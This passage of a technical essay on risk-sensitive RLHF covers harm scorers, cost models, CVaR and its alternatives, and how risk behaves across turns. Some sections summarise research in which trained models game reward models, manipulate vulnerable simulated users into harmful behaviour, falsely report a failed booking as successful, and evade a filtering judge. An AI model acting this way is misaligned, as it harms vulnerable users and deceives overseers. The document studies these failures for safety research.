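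The same problem affects continuous scores. Suppose true harm and the scorer's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors cancel out over all conversations, so the mean score is right. But the highest-scoring 1% of conversations have an average score of 3.77 and an average true harm of only 1.88. The rest is error, because an overestimate makes a conversation more likely to enter the tail. The truly worst 1% of conversations have an average harm of 2.67, so the scorer both exaggerates the harm in the tail and puts many of the wrong conversations there.

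### Reviewing, combining and trimming scores

The most dependable remedy is a second review of the conversations that the first scorer flags. Suppose human reviewers read the 1,089 flagged conversations, confirm 90% of the severe ones and wrongly confirm 5% of the rest. They would confirm 81 severe conversations and about 50 others, so 62% of the confirmed cases would be truly severe. The reviewers would have read only about 1% of the traffic.

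The review can't recover the ten severe conversations that the first judge missed. They are among 98,911 unflagged conversations, so a random check of 1,000 would probably find none. Lowering the first-stage threshold catches more of them but gives reviewers more to read. Conformal calibration, which uses human-labelled cases to keep a judge's expected error below a chosen level, can help set that threshold.

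Using several scorers can also help, as long as they make different mistakes. If two independent judges both have the error rates above, they will both flag 81 severe conversations and about ten harmless ones. In the bell-curve example, averaging four independent scorers would raise the true harm of the selected conversations from 1.88 to 2.38. But scorers built from similar language models probably share many errors. If two judges both flag a recipe because it contains the word "knife", their agreement is very little evidence of harm.

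Statisticians often deal with suspicious extreme values by removing them or limiting their influence. That is risky here because the extreme values include the cases the developer is looking for. The table shows the results of applying three such methods to P and Q on the scale 1, 3, 20 when every score is correct.

| Method | P | Q | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CVaR | 4.8 | 3.0 | Q |
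| Drop the 20 highest scores, then average the next 100 | 0.8 | 2.4 | P |
| Cap every score at 10 | 2.8 | 3.0 | P |
| Take the median of the tail instead of its mean | 1.0 | 3.0 | P |

All three methods reverse the ranking. Trimming removes only 0.2% of conversations, but these include every severe conversation that P produced. The median of the worst 1% is the VaR at 0.5%, so it also ignores how severe the conversations above that threshold are.

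The size of a score is therefore a poor reason to discount it. It is better to review the highest scores first, and to reduce a score's weight only when there is other evidence that it is unreliable, such as a large disagreement between scorers. This can still discount a real harm, since scorers may also disagree about a harm that none of them has seen before. A developer who trims high scores anyway should read the removed conversations and publish the result with and without them.

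### Cost models trained on comparisons

In training, the harm score usually comes from a cost model. Safe RLHF trains its cost model on human judgments of which of two replies is more harmful and on human labels that mark each reply as safe or unsafe. A reply with a cost above zero is classed as unsafe.

Pairwise comparisons are a weak basis for severity weights. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 3 points between two replies means that about 95% of people would call one more harmful than the other. Nearly everyone would agree that an insult is worse than a polite answer and that encouraging suicide is worse than an insult, so the two gaps could be about the same size. The gaps reflect how consistently people agree on the order, but CVaR depends on how much worse one reply is than another.

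Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that comparisons can push the cost of a reply that humans labelled safe above zero. Annotators comparing two harmless replies must still choose one as more harmful, and training on that choice raises the reply's cost. K replies have K labels but K(K − 1)/2 possible comparisons, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels.

Their example has a very safe reply with a fixed cost C₁ = −0.9 and a slightly less safe reply with cost C₂. Humans labelled both safe. With N comparisons that call the second reply more harmful, the part of the training loss that depends on C₂ is

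−N log σ(C₂ − C₁) − K log σ(−C₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The comparison term gets smaller as C₂ rises, and the label term gets smaller as C₂ falls. The loss is lowest where

σ(C₂) = (N/K) × 1/(1 + e^(C₂ − C₁)).

With K = 5 there are N = 10 comparisons, and the solution is C₂ ≈ 0.1. The cost model would classify the safe reply as unsafe.

However, the result depends on holding C₁ at −0.9. If training could also lower C₁, costs of −6 and −3 would fit both the comparisons and the labels far better, and both replies would be scored as safe. The example also assumes that every comparison counts against the same reply. It shows how the error can happen when something restricts the scores, such as limited training or a model that can't tell the replies apart well, but using comparisons doesn't always cause it.

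Pandit and colleagues replaced the comparisons with absolute labels. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 2,500 pairs of prompts and replies, each labelled safe or unsafe. Some of the safe replies contained alarming words. The model outputs a number between 0 and 1, which is higher when the reply is more likely to be unsafe. In one case, a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, and the reply suggested calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF cost model scored the reply 0.80, which counted as unsafe, and the new model scored it 0.05.

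Human experts then checked replies to 1,000 prompts. The new cost model accepted 786 of the replies from a Safe RLHF model as safe, and the experts agreed on 714. The Safe RLHF cost model accepted only 94, and the experts agreed on 86. The experts agreed with about 91% of each cost model's acceptances, but the Safe RLHF cost model rejected at least 628 replies that they considered safe. A tail objective using its scores would treat those safe replies as some of the policy's worst outcomes.

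The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from absolute labels, because the new model also had different training data, which its creators chose partly to correct this kind of mistake. The test prompts also came from their own dataset. Of the 786 accepted replies, 72 (about 9%) were unsafe, which is a lot when the concern is rare harm.

The new model also has no severity grades, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge. Its output depends on how clearly a reply breaks the rules, so an obvious but minor violation could score 0.99 and a subtle but dangerous reply 0.7. For CVaR, the natural next step is to keep the absolute labels but use several severity grades, and to set the weight of each grade using trade-off questions.

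### What corrupted feedback costs at small tail fractions

More data reduces random noise in human labels, but it doesn't necessarily correct wrong labels. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) worked out how such labels affect a policy that learns to maximise CVaR.

In their setup, the policy completes one episode at a time, and a person compares the result with a fixed reference episode. An adversary sees each honest answer and can reverse it, up to C times in K episodes. The learner never sees numerical rewards. Its regret is the total shortfall, over all episodes, between the CVaR of the best possible policy and the CVaR of the policies it actually used. When the learner knows how the environment responds to its actions, the regret is at most of the order

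(d/κ)√(K/α) + dC/(κα),

apart from logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here d is the number of features that determine the reward, and κ is a lower bound on how strongly a difference in reward affects people's answers.

When α falls from 1 to 0.01, the term for ordinary noise grows tenfold, while the term for corrupted labels grows a hundredfold. This is because CVaR multiplies the weight of an episode in the tail by up to 1/α, which magnifies an error concentrated there by the same factor.

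Dividing by K gives the average regret per episode. The noise term then shrinks as K grows, but if a constant share ε of labels is wrong, the corruption term stays at dε/(κα) however much data the developer collects. The ratio ε/α is therefore worth checking. If a developer optimises the worst 1% (α = 0.01) and 1% of labels are wrong, the ratio is 1 and the guarantee is probably useless. Actual learning may go much better than this worst-case bound, but that label error rate is still a concern.

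Ni and Lai limit the damage from false answers by giving less weight to comparisons where the current reward estimate is very uncertain, because one false answer there can move the estimate a long way. The algorithm sets each weight before the answer arrives, so unlike trimming, it can't discard an answer just because it reports something terrible. In experiments with four kinds of attack, the weighted version had consistently lower regret than an unweighted one.

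The theory assumes the reward is a linear function of known features and that the learner knows an upper limit on the number of false labels. Neither assumption is realistic for a chatbot. The dependence on α is still a useful warning because it comes mostly from the definition of CVaR.

### When training exploits the scorer

A scorer that looks accurate before training can become less accurate as the policy changes. In work from October 2026, Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter counselling model against a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences. They checked its progress on MindEval, a separate benchmark in which a language model judges multi-turn mental health conversations.

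In the main experiment, the model wrote one reply at a time to a conversation from the dataset. Its reward-model score rose throughout the 200 training steps, but its MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. Scores from two other judges also declined.

Longer episodes didn't solve the problem. In a second experiment, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and its reward was the average of the reward model's scores for those replies. Baldo and colleagues had thought the reward model might penalise repetition once it was given the policy's earlier replies. But the reward-model score again kept rising, while the MindEval score improved at first and then fell.

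Much of the single-turn decline came from formulaic writing. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and the policy often asked several questions at once. Between the peak and the later part of training, the MindEval score for natural, unrepetitive communication fell from 3.29 to 2.52, while the score for clinical accuracy and competence fell only from 3.66 to 3.54. These scores are averages, so they don't show whether the worst conversations got worse.

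The researchers then tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 comparisons targeting the bad habits to the original set of roughly 30,000 and trained the policy against the new version. MindEval scores again rose and then fell, and the policy mostly found new habits. The old and new reward models had almost the same accuracy on test comparisons (78.5% and 78.6%), so accuracy did not show which habits each would reward.

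Their own method, Dynalize, worked better. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's replies, looks for behaviour that the reward model seems to overrate, and writes a penalty for it. A judge then applies the penalties to every new reply. In the single-turn experiment, the average MindEval score over the last quarter of training was 3.84, compared with 3.39 without the penalties.

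Dynalize is well suited to catching habits that spread to many replies, but it would probably miss rare severe harm. The language model reads about 1,280 replies over 200 steps. If 0.1% of replies were severely harmful, it would read only one or two such replies. Dynalize proposes a penalty only when a behaviour appears in replies to at least two different prompts in the same sample. A developer could give the language model the replies with the worst harm scores instead of random ones, but this would still miss any harm that the scorer doesn't detect.

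### Scoring replies to vulnerable users

A scorer can be accurate overall and still be inaccurate on the replies that matter most. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1 and two companion chatbot services, Character.AI and Replika. They sorted user messages into five categories, including distress and strong beliefs, and chatbot replies into seven, including advice, follow-up questions, and a single category for boundaries, pushback or referral to outside help.

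A language model assigned the categories, and two of the researchers checked it on 300 exchanges. Its overall agreement with each of them, corrected for chance, was 0.70 and 0.59, similar to their agreement with each other, 0.66. But it found only 29–34% of the replies that the researchers had put in the category for boundaries, pushback or referral. When it did assign that category, the researchers agreed 85–92% of the time.

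Suppose a harm scorer has the same weakness, and its rubric treats a conversation as harmful when a user describes a delusion and the assistant doesn't push back. If the scorer misses two-thirds of the replies that do push back, it will place many good conversations in the tail, and training will penalise the policy for the replies the developer wanted. The scorer needs separate tests for each kind of reply and each group of vulnerable users.

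The audit found that when users were vulnerable, GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, while Replika tended to ask questions and offer warmth. Character.AI had no dominant response, perhaps because its users create many different personas. These differences in style may partly reflect how the data were collected, since the GPT-4.1 conversations came from a controlled study with 110 participants and the others from transcripts that users chose to donate.

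Over four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. When the distress came from within rather than from outside events, it also increasingly set boundaries or referred users to outside help instead of pushing back. More tentative comparisons suggest that it asked fewer questions of users with high scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness. Whether this is harmful depends on the user. The change would count as an improvement under a rubric that gives full marks for any referral, but as neglect under one that rewards attentive listening. To choose between these rubrics, a developer would need to know what happened to the users afterwards, and the audit only describes how the chatbots replied.

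### Harmed users who give high ratings

All the corrections so far assume that harmed users receive a bad score at least sometimes. If the reward is the user's own rating, they may receive a very good one. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model with this kind of reward, using simulated users.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In the therapy-like setting, a user described a problem such as gambling or drinking, the model replied, and another copy of Llama, playing the user, rated the reply from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the model on the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as positive examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as negative ones, and repeated the process with new conversations.

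Some of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings when the model encouraged a harmful wish. Background notes described these users as easily convinced by the chatbot and the other users as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage the harmful behaviour, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. In one conversation from these experiments, the model praised a gambler's plan to take medication from the pharmacy where she worked and sell it.

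In versions where half of the users were gameable, the model learned to target them even when their only distinguishing feature was a favourite colour. When the first message contained no clue, the model used the conversation itself to guess which users were gameable, and behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

CVaR can't repair such a reward and could make the problem worse. Suppose honest advice earns a rating of 8 from most users but only 3 from the gameable 2%, and harmful encouragement earns a 9 from that 2%. Because CVaR puts more weight on the lowest ratings, it could strengthen the incentive to give those users harmful encouragement.

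| Policy | Mean rating | CVaR of ratings, α = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 7.90 | 3 |
| Harmful encouragement for the gameable 2% | 8.02 | 8 |

The harmful policy gains 0.12 points under the mean but 5 under CVaR, because the gameable users who received honest advice made up the whole tail. Once the policy encourages them, their ratings become the highest, and no tail fraction up to 0.98 includes them. Williams and colleagues didn't train with CVaR, but the arithmetic suggests that a tail objective on user ratings would target this group even more strongly than ordinary training does.

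The developer therefore needs a harm score from a source other than the user, but this isn't a complete solution either. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced the harm but didn't reliably stop it. In a booking task where the booking tool always failed, the model trained without the filter learned to lie that the booking had succeeded. The model trained with the filter learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder for the judge to detect. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

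The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model on standard public benchmarks for flattery and toxicity, so these benchmarks did not reveal the harm. To find it, a developer would have to test the model on conversations with the kind of user it had learned to exploit, and have an independent judge read the replies.

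## Choosing a risk measure and a tail fraction

A risk measure is a rule for turning a long list of harm scores into the single number that training needs to optimise or limit.

As an example, policies F and G each produce ten conversations. Under F, three conversations have harm scores of 10, 2 and 2, and the other seven have no harm. Under G, four conversations have a harm score of 4, and the other six have no harm. Lower values in the table are better, and Q(q) is the harm score that a share q of conversations falls at or below.

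| Measure | Formula | F | G | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | E[H] | 1.4 | 1.6 | F |
| Probability of harm above 3 | P(H > 3) | 10% | 40% | F |
| VaR, α = 0.2 | smallest η with P(H > η) ≤ α | 2 | 4 | F |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | average of the worst two scores | 6 | 4 | G |
| Mean plus variance, c = 0.2 | E[H] + c·Var(H) | 3.17 | 2.37 | G |
| Entropic risk, λ = 2 | λ log E[exp(H/λ)] | 5.56 | 2.54 | G |
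| Linear spectral measure | ∫ 2q·Q(q) dq | 2.54 | 2.56 | F, barely |
| First-order stochastic dominance | compare every place in the sorted lists | – | – | Neither |

The choice of measure therefore decides whether one very bad conversation is worse than four fairly bad ones.

### Limits on the average and on the probability

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* writes Safe RLHF's objective, with its limit on expected harm, as

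maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ,

where c is the cost model's score. With τ = 1.5, F passes and G fails, although F has by far the worst conversation. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, accepts averages for long-run quantities whose ups and downs cancel out, but finds them hard to defend as safety limits, since nobody would be satisfied with a building that is safe on average. Helpfulness over millions of conversations may well be a long-run quantity of this kind. Harm to one user isn't.

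A limit on the probability of a severe conversation, P(H > ℓ) ≤ ε, is easier to explain to people outside the field, but the result depends on where the severity line ℓ is set. With the line at 3, F has fewer severe conversations than G, but with the line at 5, F has one and G has none. The limit also treats all harms above the line the same.

This limit is equivalent to a limit on VaR, because P(H > ℓ) ≤ ε exactly when VaR_ε(H) ≤ ℓ. A developer can partly account for severity by setting several limits, such as at most 1% of conversations with harm above 3 and at most 0.1% above 6. With a five-point rubric, a separate limit for every grade is practical.

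### Variance and exponential utility

A mean–variance objective subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average return, E[Z] − c·Var(Z). For harm scores, it adds the multiple instead. Both versions penalize all variation, including variation from conversations that went unusually well.

Suppose a policy causes a harm of 4 in every conversation. A new version causes no harm in half of its conversations and a harm of 4 in the rest. Nobody is worse off, but the score, which is the mean harm plus c times the variance, rises from 4 to 6 when c = 1. Using the standard deviation with a multiplier of 2 gives the same scores. Rockafellar describes a version that avoids this fault by counting only deviations above the mean harm and giving them a weight of at most 1.

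The mean and variance can still provide a guarantee. Cantelli's inequality states that, for any distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and any line ℓ above μ,

P(H ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²).

In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) trained agents on three simulated control tasks and required this bound to stay below 2%. The actual rate of violations settled between 0.2% and 1.6%, but the agents lost some reward by being this cautious. On a task where the agent had to cross a frozen lake, the average reward was 0.67, compared with 0.93 for a method that limited CVaR.

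The bound may be too loose for rare harm in conversations. If 30% of a policy's conversations have a harm of 1 and the rest have none, no conversation comes near a threshold of 5, but the inequality guarantees only that at most 0.9% of conversations reach it. A developer who needed a guarantee of at most 0.1% would have to reject this policy.

Entropic risk, or exponential utility, counts every conversation but gives it a weight that grows exponentially with harm. For a return Z, the formula is (1/β) log E[exp(βZ)] with a negative β. In policy F, the conversation with a harm of 10 contributes 92% of the sum inside the logarithm. A positive β instead gives the most weight to the best outcomes. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this version in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* to encourage exploration when training models on mathematical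 reasoning.

Exponential utility is smooth and needs no cut-off, but its parameter λ is hard to interpret and depends on the units of the harm score. If we divide every score by ten and leave λ at 2, F becomes the better policy, with 0.165 against 0.170. A tail fraction doesn't depend on the units.

### The Rockafellar and Uryasev form

CVaR looks awkward to optimise because the tail changes whenever the policy does. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, dealt with this by finding VaR and optimising CVaR at the same time. For a return Z, their form is

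CVaR_α(Z) = max over η of { η − (1/α) E[(η − Z)₊] },

where (·)₊ replaces a negative value with 0. The number η is a trial threshold for the tail, and (η − Z)₊ is the amount by which an outcome falls short of it.

If the return for policy F is minus the harm score, the ten returns are −10, −2, −2 and seven zeros. With α = 0.2, the expression equals η minus half the total shortfall.

| η | Total shortfall | Value |
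|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | −10 |
| −6 | 4 | −8 |
| −2 | 8 | −6 |
| −1 | 11 | −6.5 |
| 0 | 14 | −7 |

The best η is −2, which is the VaR, and the value there is −6, which is the CVaR.

Raising η by a small step adds that step to the first term, but it also increases the shortfall of every outcome below η. This subtracts the step multiplied by the share of outcomes below η and divided by α. The value therefore rises while that share is less than α and falls once it is more than α. If the share is exactly α, the value stays level until η reaches the next outcome, and VaR is the lower end of that level stretch.

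For harm scores, the corresponding formula is the minimum over η of η + (1/α) E[(H − η)₊]. With either version, a developer can adjust η and the policy together without knowing the tail in advance. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained a small network to predict η for each prompt. The formula also handles ties correctly, which matters for harm grades. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed this in a second paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*.

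### CVaR as a worst case over reweighted outcomes

CVaR is also the worst average that anyone could produce by reweighting the outcomes, if no outcome may count more than 1/α times as much as before:

CVaR_α(H) = max E[wH], with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1.

For policy F at α = 0.2, the largest allowed weight is 5. The worst-case weights are 5 for the conversations with harms of 10 and 2 and 0 for the other eight, so the weighted average harm is (50 + 10)/10 = 6, the same CVaR as before.

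For a pooled tail, this means that the CVaR at α = 0.01 is also the highest average harm the developer could see if the mix of traffic changed and no kind of conversation became more than 100 times as common. This is useful when a product is about to reach a different group of users, but it doesn't cover kinds of conversation that never appeared in the data. For a per-context tail, the reweighting applies only to the policy's possible outcomes from one starting point, so it doesn't cover a change in who the users are.

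Entropic risk can be interpreted similarly, but instead of capping the weights, it subtracts a penalty of λ times the KL divergence between the reweighted distribution and the original one.

Anyone who copies these formulas should check what α means. Rockafellar's tutorial uses α for the confidence level but gives the largest weight as 1/α, which is correct only when α is the tail fraction. At a 99% confidence level, the largest weight should be 100, but the printed formula gives 1.01, which would make the risk measure almost the same as the ordinary mean.

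### Coherence, and what VaR leaves out

Researchers in finance drew up a list of properties that a sensible risk measure should have, and they call a measure with all of them coherent. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, give four. In terms of harm scores, they are:

- **Monotonicity.** If no conversation gets worse, the risk can't go up.
- **Subadditivity.** The risk of two harms added together is at most the sum of their separate risks.
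- **Positive homogeneity.** Doubling every score doubles the risk.
- **Translation invariance.** Adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to the risk.

Acerbi and Tasche proved that CVaR meets all four, even with tied scores, provided the tail contains exactly a share α. Mean plus variance fails monotonicity, as the example with the harm of 4 showed. Entropic risk fails positive homogeneity, so its ranking can change with the units.

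VaR is not subadditive, meaning that the VaR of a total can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. Suppose one team scores dangerous medical advice and another scores encouragement of delusions. Each harm has a score of 10 in 4% of conversations and 0 in the rest, and the two never occur together. At α = 0.05, each team finds a VaR of 0 and reports no problem. But 8% of conversations have a total harm of 10, so the VaR of the total is 10. CVaR is 8 for each harm and 10 for the total, so both teams would have seen a problem if they had used it.

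VaR can also jump when α changes slightly. For policy F, VaR is 10 at α = 0.09 and 2 at α = 0.11, while CVaR only falls from 10 to 9.27. If a developer sets a safety limit on VaR between 2 and 10, the same policy could pass or fail depending on which α they choose.

However, coherence is only a minimum standard. The plain mean is coherent, and Rockafellar points out that so is a measure that depends on only one possible future. Monotonicity seems essential for conversations, and subadditivity matters if different people check different harms. The other two axioms are mostly for convenience.

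### Spectral measures and stochastic dominance

CVaR gives equal weight to everything in the tail and none to anything outside it. A spectral measure replaces this sharp edge with a weight that rises gradually along the sorted list:

ρ(H) = ∫₀¹ w(q) Q(q) dq,

where w is never negative, never decreases as harm increases, and averages 1. A constant w gives the mean. CVaR has w = 1/α for the worst α and 0 elsewhere. VaR would need all its weight at a single point, which breaks the rule that w may not decrease, so it isn't a spectral measure.

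*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* lists several other weights, including the linear weight 2q and the power weight (1 + λ)q^λ. The linear weight gives the worst 1% of conversations only about 2% of the total weight, which is why F and G are almost equal in the table. The power weight with λ = 9 gives them about 10%. A developer should calculate this share before choosing a curve, because it isn't obvious from the curve's name or shape.

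Rockafellar shows that spectral measures are mixtures of CVaRs at different tail fractions. A developer could, for example, give half the weight to the mean, 30% to the worst 10% and 20% to the worst 1%. This is probably the easiest kind of spectral measure to explain and defend.

First-order stochastic dominance avoids choosing weights. One policy dominates another if its harm is no higher at any place in the sorted list. Equivalently, its share of conversations above each severity line is no larger. Its mean, VaR, CVaR and every spectral measure are then no higher either. In many pairs of policies, however, neither dominates. For example, F has the worst single conversation, but G is worse at the second, third and fourth places. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* therefore trains with a softer version that adds up the gaps between two sorted lists. The strict version is a good first check when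 comparing finished models, because if one dominates, there is no need to argue about α.

### CVaR as an objective, a constraint or part of a mix

If a developer maximises CVaR alone, improvements outside the tail don't raise the objective. We can compare assistants A and B from the first example with an assistant C that refuses almost everything.

| Assistant | 990 conversations | 10 conversations | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.01 |
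|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −10 | 0.89 | −10 |
| B | +0.8 | −2 | 0.77 | −2 |
| C | 0 | −1.9 | −0.02 | −1.9 |

C helps nobody, but it has the best CVaR because its tail is 0.1 points better than B's and CVaR measures only the tail. The returns of C's 990 ordinary conversations could fall to −1.9 without changing its CVaR.

This also happens in practice. A model trained with CVaR weights in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* had a lower CVaR of cost than the Safe RLHF model but a higher average cost, so the increase must have come from replies outside the tail.

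A KL penalty can keep ordinary replies close to the reference model, but its effect depends on where it enters the objective. Liu and colleagues subtract it from each reply's reward before taking the CVaR, so a reply outside the tail contributes neither its reward nor its penalty, unless the penalty is large enough to push it into the tail. A separate KL penalty averaged over all replies protects ordinary behaviour more directly.

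Using CVaR as a constraint deals with C more simply:

maximise E[r], subject to CVaR_α(H) ≤ ℓ.

If we require a CVaR of at least −3 in the example, A fails, B and C pass, and B has the higher mean of the two. The limit is easy to interpret, and the developer doesn't have to decide how much helpfulness makes up for a point of severe harm. Scoring harm separately from benefit also lets us take the tail over harm scores alone, which avoids two mistakes. A tail of low returns can include an unhelpful but harmless refusal, and it can leave out a very helpful conversation that did serious harm.

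A CVaR constraint is also stricter than the matching limit on probability, because if CVaR_ε(H) ≤ ℓ, then at most a share ε of conversations can have a harm above ℓ. This holds for the true CVaR, but training uses an estimate. Tangri and Calliess tested a method that constrained CVaR to keep violations at or below 2%. It succeeded in 87% of training runs on one task, 53% on another and none on the third, where violations averaged 3.8%.

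A constraint also gives no reason to reduce harm further once harm is under the limit, and if the limit is too strict, there may be no useful policy that satisfies it. If we required a CVaR of at least −1.95 in the example, only C would pass.

A weighted mix avoids the sudden change at the limit:

maximise (1 − c) E[Z] + c · CVaR_α(Z).

B ranks first here for any c between about 0.015 and 0.89. The range is wide because A and C are extreme, and real candidates would probably be closer together. Even a small c has a large effect when α is small. With c = 0.1 and α = 0.01, a conversation in the tail has a weight of 0.9 + 0.1/0.01 = 10.9, about twelve times the weight of 0.9 given to any other conversation.

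For a chatbot, the best default seems to be maximizing average reward with a limit on the CVaR of harm, because people outside the training team can understand and debate the limit. Mixing the two into one objective is better when nobody can say what limit is achievable, or when harm should keep falling after it reaches an acceptable level.

### Choosing the tail fraction

Reducing α moves CVaR from the mean towards the single worst outcome. Suppose that 0.1% of conversations are severe and that the scorer ranks all of them above the rest. In 10,000 conversations, the tail then looks like this:

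| α | Conversations in the tail | Severe ones | Severe share of the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

At α = 0.1, severe conversations make up only 1% of the tail, so a policy can improve its CVaR mostly by reducing mild harm. At α = 0.001, the tail consists entirely of severe conversations, but a training batch of 1,000 conversations has only one in its tail, and in 37% of batches that one isn't severe. Tangri and Calliess found that the relative variance of a CVaR estimate from N outcomes grows in proportion to 1/(αN), so keeping the same relative precision when α is ten times smaller takes about ten times as many conversations.

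An imperfect scorer is another reason against choosing a very small α. In the earlier false-alarm example, only about 8% of the judge's flags were correct. If all flagged conversations receive the same score, the worst 1% and the worst 0.1% both come from the flagged group, and about 8% of the conversations in each are severe. Reducing α from 0.01 to 0.001 would then discard nine-tenths of the tail without increasing the proportion of severe conversations in it.

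Liu and colleagues argue that no single α suits every use. They recommend a small α for medical or legal advice and a larger one for casual conversation or creative writing, where too much caution makes a model less helpful. Their policy takes α as an input, so α can change after training.

This advice makes sense for products with a narrow purpose, but it's a poor fit for a general assistant because some of the worst conversations begin as casual chat or role-play, where it would allow a larger α. If users can set α, a person who enjoys having a delusion confirmed could choose the less cautious setting, so the operator should probably set at least an upper limit.

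### A larger tail with steeper severity weights

Another way to give severe harm more influence is to keep a larger α and raise the score for severe conversations. Suppose α = 0.1 for the same 10,000 conversations, and the other 990 in the tail each have a harm of 1.

| Score for a severe conversation | CVaR | Severe conversations' share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.19 | 17% |
| 100 | 1.99 | 50% |

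The main argument for this approach is that every batch supplies tail conversations to learn from, 100 in a batch of 1,000, and many of these may be milder versions of the severe ones. A policy that learns not to flatter a user's doubtful business plan may also become less likely to confirm a delusion. The approach also requires the developer to state explicitly how much worse severe harm is than milder harm, whereas a small α leaves part of that judgement implicit in the cut-off.

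Steeper weights also make the CVaR noisier, because each severe conversation moves it much further and there are still only ten of them. In repeated samples of 10,000, the number of severe conversations would typically vary by about three. That changes the CVaR by about 0.3 if each severe conversation scores 100, compared with 0.06 if each scores 20. The effect of scoring errors grows in the same proportion.

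The weights may also not reflect people's values. For example, people might think that one severe conversation is as bad as 20 mild ones, but the severe conversation might be scored 100 times as high only to compensate for a tail that is too wide. The policy would then accept up to 99 additional mild harms to prevent one severe harm.

The larger tail helps mainly when mild and severe harms have the same causes. If most of the tail consists of rude jokes and the severe cases involve suicide, training the model to make fewer rude jokes won't make the severe cases safer. A developer can check for shared causes by reading a sample of conversations from the tail, or by testing whether earlier changes that reduced mild harm also reduced severe harm.

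A developer can reasonably set the severity weights from trade-off questions before choosing α. For training, α could be several times the estimated share of severe conversations, so perhaps 0.005 to 0.01 when that share is 0.1%. For evaluation, α can be smaller because the developer can use more conversations and more human review. The developer should fix α before seeing the results and publish CVaR at several tail fractions, because a choice made afterwards could favour either A or B.

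The α used in training also needs review as the policy improves. If severe conversations fall from 0.1% to 0.01% of all conversations, their share of the tail at α = 0.01 drops from 10% to 1%, and training would again focus mostly on milder harm.

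## Risk across many turns

A limit on the CVaR of whole conversations doesn't determine which reply the assistant should give at turn 5. The expected harm of a conversation is the harm so far plus the average harm still to come, so a developer can find the best plan by choosing the best reply in each state separately. CVaR doesn't split up in this way. A reply that is best when the developer plans from the start can look wrong once the conversation reaches that state. Researchers call such a risk measure time-inconsistent.

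### A plan that reverses halfway

Suppose α = 0.75. Half of all conversations reach a distressed state and end with a harm of 10, whatever the assistant does. The other half reach a calm state, where the assistant chooses between two replies. The cautious reply always leads to a harm of 4. The gamble leads to a harm of 0 or 5.5 with equal probability.

| Comparison | Cautious reply | Gamble | Better |
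|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR from the start, α = 0.75 | 8.0 | 8.5 | Cautious |
| CVaR in the calm state, α = 0.75 | 4.0 | 3.67 | Gamble |
| CVaR in the calm state, α = 0.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 | Cautious |
| Mean from the start | 7.0 | 6.4 | Gamble |
| Mean in the calm state | 4.0 | 2.75 | Gamble |

The mean favours the gamble at both points, but CVaR at α = 0.75 changes its answer. From the start, the worst 75% of conversations contains all the distressed ones (50%) and the worst half of the calm ones (25%):

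- cautious reply: (0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 4)/0.75 = 8.0
- gamble: (0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 5.5)/0.75 = 8.5

A developer who reapplies α = 0.75 in the calm state averages harm over the worst 75% of calm conversations only. For the gamble, these are all the conversations with a harm of 5.5 and half of those with a harm of 0, so the CVaR is (0.5 × 5.5 + 0.25 × 0)/0.75 = 3.67.

The two comparisons use different tail fractions in the calm state. Of 100 conversations, 75 are in the tail, and 50 of those are distressed. The other 25 come from the 50 calm conversations, so the original plan implies a tail fraction of 0.5 in the calm state. At that fraction, every harm in the gamble's tail is 5.5, and the cautious reply is again better.

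If a share p of conversations becomes distressed, the implied fraction is (0.75 − p)/(1 − p). At p = 0.2 this equals 0.69 and the two replies tie. When distress is less common than that, the gamble is better from the start as well. At p = 0.75 or more, distressed conversations fill the whole tail, and nothing the assistant does for calm users affects the CVaR. The best reply to a calm user therefore depends on how often other conversations become distressed. That seems reasonable if any user could have ended up in either state, but it's harder to defend if the calm and distressed users are different people.

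Pooled and per-context tails differ for the same reason, since the user's opening message is also a random step. In the earlier comparison of policies P and Q, crises made up 5% of traffic and α was 0.05. The pooled tail fraction was therefore 1 in a crisis and 0 elsewhere, while the per-context tail fraction was 0.05 in both cases.

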